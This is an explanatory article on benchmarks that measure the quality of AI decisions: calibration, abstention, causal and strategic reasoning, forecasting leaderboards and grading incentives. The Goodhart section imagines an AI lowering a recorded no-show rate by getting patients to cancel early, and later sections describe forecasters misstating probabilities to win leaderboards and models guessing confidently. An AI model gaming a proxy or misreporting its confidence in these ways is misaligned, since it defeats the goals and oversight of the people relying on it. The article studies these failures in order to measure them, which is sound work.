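# Benchmarks for the Quality of AI Decisions: Calibration, Abstention, Causal and Strategic Reasoning, and Resistance to Gaming

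## What it means to measure the quality of a decision

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring a system's performance on them. Most benchmarks consist of questions with known answers, and the score is the number answered correctly. This works well for arithmetic but less well for a system that recommends or takes actions, because a decision is made before its outcome is known, and that outcome can depend partly on luck. Decision quality is how well a choice fits the information, options and goals at the time, not how it turned out.

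The distinction is much older than AI. It comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when consequences are uncertain. Most of the terms researchers now use to test language models come from there too.

### Decisions and outcomes

People who judge decisions tend to let the result sway them, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and lengthen his life, but that kills 8% of the people who have it. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, though the odds were the same. Across all the matched pairs of cases, the gap averaged 0.70 points. In the studies where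 subjects were asked whether outcomes should count, they mostly agreed that they should not.

Outcomes are still evidence of a decision's quality. A judge who does not know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably infer something from a disaster, and both can learn about the odds from a run of similar decisions. Baron and Hershey add that outcomes deserve more weight when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a methodological study of language models' choices, is stricter. It accepts outcomes as a direct measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision-maker has the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities.

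Poker players call it "resulting" when someone judges a play by whether it won. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) borrows the example but describes the correct play as the one most likely to win, which leaves out the stakes. A player who can risk 10 for a one-in-five chance of gaining 100 should take the bet even though it will usually lose, because the expected gain of 20 exceeds the expected loss of 8.

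Replacing outcomes with expert labels helps only partly. *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Helzner, 2026) gives the example of an insurer whose system decides which claims need specialist review. A label on an old claim may record one reviewer's opinion, local practice in a particular year, or whether the claim later became expensive, in which case the label still depends partly on luck. Helzner does not reject labelled tests, but he distinguishes agreement with labels from whether the system combined its information and preferences according to a stated standard.

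### The parts of a decision

Stating a standard means first taking the decision apart. There are the options. There are beliefs about the facts that the decision-maker does not control, expressed as probabilities. There are payoffs, which say how good or bad each result would be. And there is a rule that turns all of this into a choice. The usual rule is to maximise expected utility, the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities:

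$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $A$ is an act, $o$ is a possible outcome, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of that outcome if one chooses $A$, and $U(o)$ is its payoff. People often depart from this rule, but it remains the most common standard for judging decisions.

Before a benchmark can count a choice as wrong, it has to specify how much better one result is than another, not only which is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If getting wet is worth 0, carrying the umbrella 5, and walking dry without it 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the payoffs are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order of the results is the same, but leaving the umbrella is better, by 4.4 to 4.

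Regret measures the size of an error as the expected payoff of the best available choice minus the expected payoff of the choice made. A perfect decision has zero regret regardless of the outcome.

### A clinic that phones its patients

Suppose a clinic's MRI scanner stands idle when patients miss their appointments, so an AI reads the appointment records and advises staff whom to phone with a reminder. *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance* describes a similar scheme at an English hospital trust, which bought a risk model, sorted patients into low, medium and high risk, and had clerks phone the high-risk ones first.

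Suppose an idle slot costs the clinic 200 francs and a call costs 5. Anna has a 30% chance of missing her scan without a call and 24% with one. Bruno has a 40% chance without a call and 39% with one.

| Patient | Expected cost without a call | Expected cost with a call | Better choice | Regret of the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60 francs | 53 francs | Phone | 7 francs |
| Bruno | 80 francs | 83 francs | Do not phone | 3 francs |

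If the staff phone Anna and she misses the scan anyway, the clinic loses 205 francs, but the decision to call her was still right. The table also shows that Bruno is the wrong patient to call, even though he is more likely to miss his scan, because a call barely reduces that risk.

A phone call to a patient is an intervention, meaning an action, taken or recommended by an AI system, that sets a variable in the world instead of observing it. Statisticians write "do(call)" to distinguish making a call from observing that one was made. To know what its decision will achieve, a clinic needs the chance that the patient attends if it decides to phone, which is different from the chance that the patient attends given that someone phoned and the patient picked up.

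*From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the University Hospital of Zurich in which a model predicted missed appointments much better than chance, but phoning high-risk patients barely changed how many they missed. The team trained the model on 38,141 appointments and tested it on others. In the test, 38% of the ten patients it ranked riskiest each week missed their appointments, against about 17% of patients picked at random. Staff then phoned 274 high-risk patients and left 460 others alone, choosing at random whom to call on calling days. The phoned group missed 21.9% of their appointments and the control group 22.0%. Within the phoned group, people who answered missed 18.4% and people who did not answer missed 26.7%, perhaps because those who pick up the phone are largely those who would have come anyway.

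But the trial was small, and a standard calculation from its counts suggests the true effect could be as large as about six percentage points in either direction. At the prices supposed above, a call pays for itself if it cuts missed appointments by two and a half points. *Prediction without intervention* (Flagel, 2026) cites better results at other clinics, from a review of three randomised trials of calls to patients whom a model had flagged. The median risk of missing an appointment in those trials was 0.61 times the control group's. Nobody has yet directly compared targeted reminders with untargeted ones, so it is unclear how much the prediction itself contributes.

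### Six properties of the clinic's adviser

Low regret on a handful of patients would not say much about why the AI chose well, or whether it would go on doing so. Researchers therefore test narrower properties. In the clinic they come to this:

| Property | What it would mean in the clinic |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Of the patients to whom the AI gives a 30% chance of missing without a call, about 30% miss when nobody phones. |
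| Abstention | When a record is too thin to support advice, or nobody has said what a call costs, the AI says that it cannot tell. |
| Causal prediction | The AI predicts how far a call would lower each patient's risk: six points for Anna, one for Bruno. |
| Counterfactual sensitivity | The advice on Anna changes if she confirmed this morning, and stays the same if only the spelling of her street changes. |
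| Strategic reasoning | The AI foresees that if the clinic double-books the slots of patients who do not confirm, some will confirm without meaning to come. |
| Goodhart robustness | The AI tries to get more patients scanned, even where it could lower the recorded no-show rate more cheaply in some other way. |

The proxy in the last row is a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. The Zurich hospital counts a no-show when a patient gives less than two days' notice. An AI told to reduce no-shows could persuade patients who might not come to cancel three days ahead. The no-show rate would fall, but the scanner would be just as idle unless other patients took the slots.

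In practice, a system can have some of these properties and lack others. The Zurich model had some skill at predicting who would miss but contained no estimate of what a call would do. Language models can similarly state uncertainty without acting on it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer or decline hard exam questions, with one point for a correct answer, none for declining and a stated penalty for an error. At a penalty of ten points, answering has a positive expected score only if the model is at least 91% sure. DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode reported an average confidence of 76% at penalties of ten and above, and its choices matched what its own confidence implied only 12% of the time. When the experimenters applied the payoff rule mechanically to the model's stated confidence, its average score, on a scale that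 adjusts for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.61 to −0.03.

That model had a usable warning signal and did not use it, but it was also badly calibrated, so it is not an example of a calibrated system that fails to abstain. A test that only asks questions would miss this failure because the stated belief and the scored answer are then the same output, as *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out. The gap between stated beliefs and actions does not affect every model. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models choosing which contracts to accept behaved roughly rationally given their own stated chances of success, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that more capable models come significantly closer to acting on the probabilities they state.

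Even within one property, a system can be strong in one part and weak in another. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) simulates greenhouses, data centres and hospital wards in which something has gone wrong, and gives the AI 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a repair. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in fewer than 4% of these worlds, yet it scored 96% on a companion set of causal questions that stated what to find. GPT-6 Astra did better on the repairs (43%) but worse on the questions (62%). Some of Astra's weakness may come from the software around the model, because its score on the companion suite's main tasks rose from 41% to 77% under a simpler set-up. Gemini's failure is harder to explain away. In a clinic, an adviser with this weakness could interpret the results of a trial but fail to propose running one.

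### Why anyone wants such measures

The demand for these benchmarks comes mostly from people who expect to rely on AI advice that they cannot easily check. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) makes the broadest case, arguing that AI will take over much of the work of finding facts, forecasting and analysing policy. It considers governments and the leading AI companies especially important users, because their decisions will carry the most weight when very powerful systems first arrive. Good benchmarks would give developers a target and show those users when the advice had become worth taking. Another concern is that it is easier to check whether an adviser persuaded someone than whether it persuaded them of something true, so without deliberate effort AI may improve faster at persuading people than at persuading them of the truth.

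The essay acknowledges its weak point, that officials and executives may rely on their general impression of how clever a model is and ignore specialised tests. That seems a real possibility. It makes benchmarks less useful for persuading people, but it matters much less when they are used by someone who already has to choose a system.

Other researchers have more immediate uses in mind. Helzner notes that a senior claims adjuster brings years of training and professional norms to a case, while a company that hands triage to an AI has to write its standard down. Chen and colleagues want to know whether AI can serve as a research partner that chooses its own experiments. When an AI agent acts alone, nobody is there to stop a poor choice before it takes effect.

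### Families of tests

A single published list of questions becomes less useful over time, so much of this work uses benchmark families. A benchmark family is a set of tests that measure one property and share rules for generating and scoring items, which lets anyone make new items by varying stated parameters.

A clear specimen comes from Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Each item shows the model a table of past cases with zero, one, three or five yes-or-no features, followed by a new case. The generator fixes the true probability for the new case anywhere from 1/50 to 49/50. The model reports that probability under a proper scoring rule (one that pays best, on average, for an honest report), and in separate prompts chooses an action under nine different settings of the costs. Because the true probability is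 known, total regret splits exactly in two:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{belief}} + R_{\text{opt}}$$

The first part, belief loss, is the regret the model would incur by acting on its stated belief. The second is the regret its actual choice adds to or removes from that amount. In Anna's case, if the AI thinks a call would lower her risk by one point instead of six, and so advises against phoning, the 7 francs of regret are all belief loss. If it correctly says six points but still advises against phoning, all 7 francs fall in the second part. If it says one point but recommends the call anyway, belief loss is 7 francs, the second part is −7, and total regret is zero, so the decision is good even though the AI's stated reasons don't support it.

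Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 with moderate reasoning had no regret on items with zero or one feature. As features were added, the leading models' errors came mainly from belief loss. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 erred mostly in choosing an action, even on the easy items. Even when given the probabilities, it picked the action they implied only 87% to 90% of the time.

Other benchmarks test abstention and strategic reasoning. AbstentionBench, as *TIAR* (2026) describes it, gathers 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer for reasons such as a false premise or out-of-date information. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) scores models at every move of games with hidden information, and found that the models' stated beliefs were only 16% to 29% of the way from a uniform guess to the correct equilibrium belief.

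A few suites measure two or three of these properties together. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), which tests when a model should rely on an imperfect partner, measures regret and uses paired cases to check whether the decision changes or stays the same as it should. The repair worlds of Chen and colleagues include a trap in which one control improves the reported reading without affecting the true objective. No published suite appears to cover all six properties as of October 2026, though one could have been missed in a literature this large. Adding up scores from separate families would not give a valid overall measure, because regret depends on the costs and probabilities used in each test. Sun and colleagues warn against comparing averages across tasks where these differ. A clinic choosing an adviser would have to run several tests and compare the results side by side.

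## Calibration: whether stated probabilities can be trusted

The decision to phone Anna depended on two probabilities, her risk of missing the scan with a call and her risk without one. When an AI supplies such numbers, the staff need a reason to trust them. One appointment cannot show whether the numbers are right, because both are compatible with Anna coming or not coming. An AI is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the events happen, and testing this requires a large set of forecasts.

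### Scoring a probability

Let $f$ be the forecast and $Y$ the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Full calibration means that, for every probability $v$ the forecaster uses,

$$E[Y \mid f = v] = v$$

Researchers often measure departures from this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average forecast in each bin, $\bar f_k$, with the share of its events that happened, $\bar y_k$. Then they average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the forecasts:

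$$ECE = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl|\bar f_k - \bar y_k\bigr|$$

The result depends somewhat on how wide the bins are. Errors in opposite directions cancel within a wide bin, and a narrow bin may hold so few forecasts that its result is mostly due to chance.

ECE only makes sense for a group of forecasts. The Brier score and log loss can rate a single forecast $p$ of an outcome $y$:

$$\text{Brier} = (p-y)^2 \qquad \text{log loss} = -\bigl[y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\bigr]$$

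Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. They differ most on confident mistakes. If a forecaster says 1% and the event happens, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.6. Saying 0.01% instead raises the Brier score only to 1.00 but doubles the log loss to 9.2.

Both are proper scoring rules, so an honest report gets the best expected score. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. If the forecaster believes the probability is $q$ and reports $p$, its expected score is

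$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$
$$= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The reported probability affects only the first term, which is zero only when $p = q$. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, lacks this property because it scores 51% and 99% the same. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) accept accuracy as a sanity check but never as the main measure on yes-or-no questions.

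### How a calibrated forecaster can be useless

Grouping forecasts by their stated probability splits the average Brier score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(f_k-\bar y_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2 \;+\; \bar y(1-\bar y)$$

The first term is calibration error. The second is resolution, which some researchers call refinement. It measures how well the forecaster separates frequent events from rare ones. The last term depends only on $\bar y$, the overall frequency of the events, which the forecaster cannot change.

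Suppose half of a set of events each have a 90% chance of happening and the other half 10%. Three forecasters would score as follows over many events:

| Forecaster | ECE | Calibration error in the Brier score | Resolution | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Says 80% and 20% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Says 90% and 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

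Scoring forecasters on calibration alone can reward uninformative forecasts. The forecaster who always says 50% gets the same ECE as the perfect forecaster and a better ECE than the one who says 80% and 20%, even though a constant 50% doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

Paleka and colleagues give a less artificial example. A hundred cardinals are about to elect one of themselves pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster looks worse calibrated, because 20% of its 10% forecasts came true, but its Brier score is better, at 0.0085 against 0.0099. The tiny sample is part of the problem, because with five front-runners and one winner, the share of 10% forecasts that come true can only be 0% or 20%.

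The Brier score gives little weight to rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses scores about 0.125. One who has no insight into the rare events but does somewhat better than chance on the coin tosses scores about 0.10, a better score, since lower is better. An organisation that worries mainly about rare disasters should probably not choose an adviser by average Brier score.

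### Acting on the numbers

Calibration lets a user choose actions based on forecasts without knowing how the forecaster works, and without the forecaster knowing the user's payoffs. When a calibrated forecaster gives an event a 30% chance, the event happens in 30% of such cases. Whatever the payoffs are, the average payoff of any action across those cases therefore equals the expected payoff calculated from a 30% probability. The action with the highest expected payoff is then best on average, and the same holds for every other forecast. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2026) states that when forecasts are calibrated, no rule for turning them into actions does better than acting as if they were correct.

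But this only compares rules that use only the forecast, and it also holds for the forecaster who always says 50%. Suppose a precaution costs 3 and prevents a loss of 10, so it is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss exceeds 30%. In the example above, someone who trusts the constant 50% takes the precaution every time and pays 3. Someone who trusts the 80% and 20% forecasts takes it only for the likelier half of the events, and their average cost, including losses, is 2. The miscalibration does no harm here because 80% and the true 90% are both above 30%. If the precaution cost 8.5, the same person would wrongly skip it for the likelier events and lose an average of 9 on each of them instead of paying 8.5.

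The Brier score can be read as an average over all such cases. Suppose the loss is 1 and the cost of the precaution is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Then someone who acts on $p$ when the true probability is $q$ has an expected regret of $\tfrac{1}{2}(p-q)^2$, half the first term in the proof above. The Behavioral Alignment Score does something similar for the choice between answering and abstaining.

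The guarantee weakens when a forecast covers more than one yes-or-no event. A patient might attend, cancel in time, arrive too late or not come at all. The forecast is then a list of probabilities, and full calibration has to hold for every list the forecaster might give. The data needed to achieve this without making the forecasts less accurate grow exponentially with the number of outcomes, so developers settle for less. Kiyani and colleagues describe these weaker guarantees with a set $\mathcal{H}$ of test functions, and require that the forecast errors average to zero when weighted by any of them:

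$$E\bigl[h(f)\,(Y-f)\bigr] = 0 \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}$$

If $\mathcal{H}$ contains every function, this is full calibration. If it contains only a constant, the forecasts only have to be right on average, and acting on them can be worse than ignoring them. Suppose a forecaster says 80% for half the cases, where the true chance is 20%, and 20% for the other half, where the true chance is 80%. Its average forecast is still correct. But a user facing the precaution that costs 3 would take it in the first half and skip it in the second, for an average cost of 5.5, compared with 3 for always taking it.

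Kiyani and colleagues propose choosing the rule that does best in the worst case the guarantee allows, which in this example means taking the precaution every time. They also prove that this kind of user doesn't need full calibration. If the forecasts are "decision calibrated", taking them at face value is again the best worst-case rule. Decision calibration means roughly that the forecasts are right on average within each group of cases where they would lead a particular user to the same action. One forecaster can satisfy this condition for many users at once, but a user with unusual payoffs still has to check that it holds for them, whereas full calibration covers any payoff.

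### ForecastBench

The cleanest way to test forecasts is to ask about events that have not happened yet. ForecastBench does this in rounds of 500 questions. Half are "market" questions, taken from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. The rest are "dataset" questions, which a program writes from templates and public data, such as whether a share price will be higher on some date. The benchmark adjusts each Brier score for question difficulty and converts the result, $B$, to an index, $100(1-\sqrt{B})$. Before the adjustment, a forecaster who always answered 50% would score 50. The human standard comes from 39 superforecasters, people with long records of unusually accurate forecasts, who answered one set of questions in July 2024.

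In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably matched the superforecasters' accuracy. The best system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information, has several models make forecasts, and uses another model to combine them. A test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind gave 0.14 to 0.16. The tests found no significant difference, but this does not show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The institute adds that it has to extrapolate from the 2024 human forecasts and that this becomes less reliable over time.

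Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* mainly objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline is frozen. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. Its post *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports a concern that, with new AI systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human baseline by luck. The institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026.

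ForecastBench scores need careful reading because their scale can change. In April 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI scored 75.8. By 11 August, the superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi's system had 76.6. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public code and data, attributes the superforecasters' drop to a change in the scale. For market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's, then adds back the average difficulty of the whole pool of questions. The pool had become harder, so the superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points even though their forecasts and their margin over the market had not changed.

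A bigger problem is that the prompts for market questions include a recent market price. Dominus calculates that a forecaster who simply repeated this price would score 70.9, and that 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better. The benchmark's own baseline models typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. So a typical model gets most of its apparent skill on these questions from the price, and would score slightly higher by copying it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters score about five points more than a forecaster who copies the price, but the superforecasters' score is based on only 57 resolved market questions.

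Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it after correction for multiple testing. The scores use the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days after the price in the prompts, so the comparison is a little harsher than that description suggests.

In 2025, Paleka and colleagues warned about this kind of copying and proposed measuring how much a system adds to the crowd's forecast. ForecastBench's adjustment for market questions comes close to measuring this. According to Dominus, ForecastBench's builders chose the adjustment so that a forecaster could rank above the market only by outperforming it.

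Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by giving people and AI systems the same live questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a lead far too small to rule out chance (p = 0.935) and down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot. Together with the ForecastBench results, this makes it fairly believable that AI systems roughly match human forecasters on ordinary questions, but not that they surpass them.

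### Testing on the past

Live questions can take months to resolve, and nobody can rerun the test under the same conditions because the web will have changed. The usual shortcut is a backtest, in which researchers ask a model about past events whose outcomes should not have been available to it. If a question will never be resolved, researchers can check only whether the model's probabilities are logically consistent with each other.

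Answers leak into backtests in several ways. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows it is being graded in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until she turned 100 in 2026. They found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another. Search engines also leak later information. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous only later.

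Questions that a program writes from news stories are especially easy to exploit, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such dataset includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Paleka and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model from 2021 on questions from that dataset and gave it no documents to read. The model still picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time.

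Bench to the Future 2 is a backtest that closes most of these gaps. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues used 1,417 questions written in October 2025 and resolved that December, and removed any whose outcome was knowable in advance. They also saved about 15 million documents when the questions were written, and the AI agents search this frozen collection instead of the live web. Only models whose training data end before October 2025 can be tested. Claude Opus 4.7 had to be excluded because its training data already contained some of the answers.

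The calibration error and resolution below come from a test in which each agent did its own research. In a separate test, the same models received research summaries prepared in advance and could not search further.

| Model | Brier score, own research | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score, supplied research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 | 0.141 |
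| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.163 |

Although Grok was the best calibrated of the four, it was also the least accurate, so choosing a forecaster by calibration alone would have meant choosing the worst one. The three-part formula implies that always stating the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.20, so Grok's forecasts contained some information about individual questions, but much less than Opus's did.

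The last column separates research from judgement. Opus led when it chose its own searches but fell behind Gemini when both had the same material, which suggests that its advantage came from finding information. A longer prompt with forecasting advice complicates this a little, because it brought Gemini to 0.129 on the supplied research, while Opus stayed at 0.131 with its own research.

Liptay and colleagues say the benchmark can detect differences in Brier score as small as 0.004. The smallest difference in their main comparisons is 0.007 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.011), so the claim is plausible for forecasters that tend to make similar errors. A gap of 0.01 would arise if one forecaster were 10 percentage points further from the true probability on every question, or 50 points further on one question in 25.

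The paper comes from FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose own system did best on a slightly smaller set of questions, with a Brier score of 0.119 and a calibration error of 0.002. A 72% forecast can be wrong through bad luck alone, so to find real mistakes, expert forecasters reviewed both Opus's worst results and the cases where it did worst relative to the stronger system. They found serious reasoning errors in 24 of 130 cases. In one, Opus gave a 72% chance that Nigerian university lecturers would call a new nationwide strike, based on their union president's threat that there would be "no going back". The stronger system put the chance at 30%, based on progress in the negotiations and the approaching Christmas closure, and the union settled.

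### Skewed questions and bold bets

Freezing a benchmark's collection of documents does not make its questions more varied. When Paleka and colleagues examined ForecastBench, 3,220 of its 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflicts and followed two templates. These questions affect the final score less than their number suggests, because ForecastBench gives market and dataset questions equal weight overall. The institute also planned to update the dataset questions in autumn 2026. Bench to the Future 2 covers a wider mix, from court cases to extreme weather, but acknowledges that it leans towards geopolitics, policy and economics.

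Errors in the answer key can also reward forecasters for understating their confidence. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% when an AI resolves questions automatically, and log loss heavily penalizes confident forecasts that are marked wrong. In a simple model where true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and 3% of the recorded answers are wrong, a forecaster who never goes below about 6% or above 94% gets a better expected score than one who reports the exact probabilities.

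The most serious objection to leaderboards is that when events share a common cause, forecasters can improve their chance of coming first by misstating their probabilities, even though a proper scoring rule gives honest forecasts the best expected score. Suppose a contest asks about many flips of one coin, which is equally likely to land heads two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time. The honest forecast for each flip is a 50% chance of heads, with a log loss of 0.69. A gambler who says 67% every time gets about 0.64 if the coin favours heads and 0.87 if it favours tails. That average of 0.75 is worse than the honest forecaster's score, but the gambler still beats the honest forecaster half the time. If a second gambler says 33% every time, then over enough flips one of the two gamblers will almost certainly win.

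An election or a war can act like the coin, since it affects the answers to many questions at once. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to arranging his answers to maximise his chance of winning. It is unclear whether language models do anything similar, but developers who enter many systems and publicise the best one could get the same effect by accident. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, so that one lucky guess does not decide the result. ForecastBench has run dozens of rounds since 2024, which makes it less vulnerable to lucky guesses than Bench to the Future 2, which covers less than three months.

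The benchmark developers do not seem to have responded directly to the pitfalls paper by Paleka and colleagues. The benchmarks' designs guard against leaked answers better than against bold bets, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that ForecastBench has fewer obvious leaks than other datasets.

For someone who has to act, the more serious gap may be that nearly all these questions are about what will happen, not what would happen if someone intervened. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on such conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. The experts consulted for the piece expected gradual improvement and thought the best human forecasters were still ahead.

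## Abstention: when a system should decline to answer or act

Abstention means declining to answer or act, which includes replying that a question cannot be answered as posed. Users can learn from a calibrated probability how likely an answer is to be right, but not whether the system should give that answer.

The clinic's AI may lack knowledge because a patient's record contains too little information, or the question may be faulty because nobody has said what a call costs. A fuller record would solve the first problem, but the faulty question has no correct answer until someone supplies that cost. Confidence thresholds deal only with lack of knowledge, so faulty questions need a different kind of test.

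### How sure a system should be

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $L$ points and abstaining earns 0. A system with probability $c$ of being right expects to score

$$c - (1-c)L$$

if it answers. This is at least zero when

$$c \ge \frac{L}{1+L} = t$$

so $t$ is the threshold above which answering pays. With $L = 3$ the threshold is 75%. At 60% confidence, answering has an expected score of $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so the system should abstain. At 80% it has an expected score of $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$, so the system should answer.

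With the same figures, answering at 60% loses 0.6 points on average, and abstaining at 80% gives up an average of 0.2. This loss is the regret of the mistake, and in general it equals $(1+L)\,|c-t|$. Because regret grows with the penalty, Wang and colleagues divide it by $1+L$ when they compare mistakes made under different penalties.

Scoring an abstention as zero is only a convention. If declining loses $k$ points because a member of staff then has to look up the answer, the threshold for answering falls to $(L-k)/(1+L)$. With $L = 3$ and $k = 1$ it is 50%, so a system that is 60% sure should now answer. Declining may not be neutral for an AI that acts, either. If the clinic's AI won't advise on Anna and nobody phones her, the clinic's expected loss is 7 francs, the same as if the AI had advised against the call.

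### One score for every penalty

A test with a single penalty only checks whether a system's confidence falls on the correct side of one threshold. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, average over all of them. Their Behavioral Alignment Score imagines one user for each threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. The user accepts the model's answer if its stated confidence $s$ is at least $t$, gains 1 if the answer is right, and loses $t/(1-t)$, which is $L$ written in terms of $t$, if it is wrong. Users with thresholds above $s$ abstain and score nothing, so the total is an integral from 0 to $s$. For a correct answer it is

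$$\int_0^s 1\,dt = s$$

and for a wrong one

$$-\int_0^s \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s + \ln(1-s)$$

If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected score is $s + (1-p)\ln(1-s)$. Its slope, $1 - (1-p)/(1-s)$, is zero only at $s = p$, so an honest report does best. When $p$ is 0.9, the expected scores are:

| Stated confidence | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.43 |
| 80% | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.67 |
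| 99% | 0.53 |
| 99.9% | 0.31 |

The penalty here for overstating confidence by nine points is more than four times the penalty for understating it by ten. Wu and colleagues present this asymmetry as the main advantage of their score over log loss and the Brier score, but it comes from how they set the scale. If a correct answer instead earns 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining $t$, the recommended choices at any single threshold stay the same. But the regret averaged over all thresholds becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}(p-s)^2$, as it did for the precautions earlier, and the penalty for stating 99% is slightly smaller than for stating 80%. The Behavioral Alignment Score suits users for whom an error can do many times more harm than a correct answer does good. It may be too severe for other users, and a single wrong answer stated with 100% confidence would make a model's average score minus infinity.

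A model that states no confidence in any of its answers scores zero, because every user then abstains. All twelve models that Wu and colleagues tested scored below zero on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o got 11.7% of the answers right and scored −5.06, roughly what it would have scored by giving each of its wrong answers 99.9% confidence. The open model GPT-oss got 75% right and scored 0.57. Adjusting the stated confidence afterwards, using a separate set of graded answers, improved the scores.

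### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The Behavioral Alignment Score assumes that someone compares the stated confidence with a threshold. Usually nobody does, and the model decides for itself whether to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, offer an explanation of why models so often answer when they should not. A hallucination, in their sense, is a plausible falsehood stated with confidence. Their argument has five steps:

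1. A model trained to predict text will make errors about facts that follow no pattern, even if the text contains no falsehoods. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.
2. Later training could teach the model to admit that it does not know. But under right-or-wrong grading an admission earns zero, the same as an error, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score.
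3. Most influential benchmarks grade this way. Of ten that the team examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.
4. Developers use these scores to choose training data, methods and models.
5. Development therefore favours models that guess, and a few separate tests for hallucination cannot outweigh all the benchmarks that reward it.

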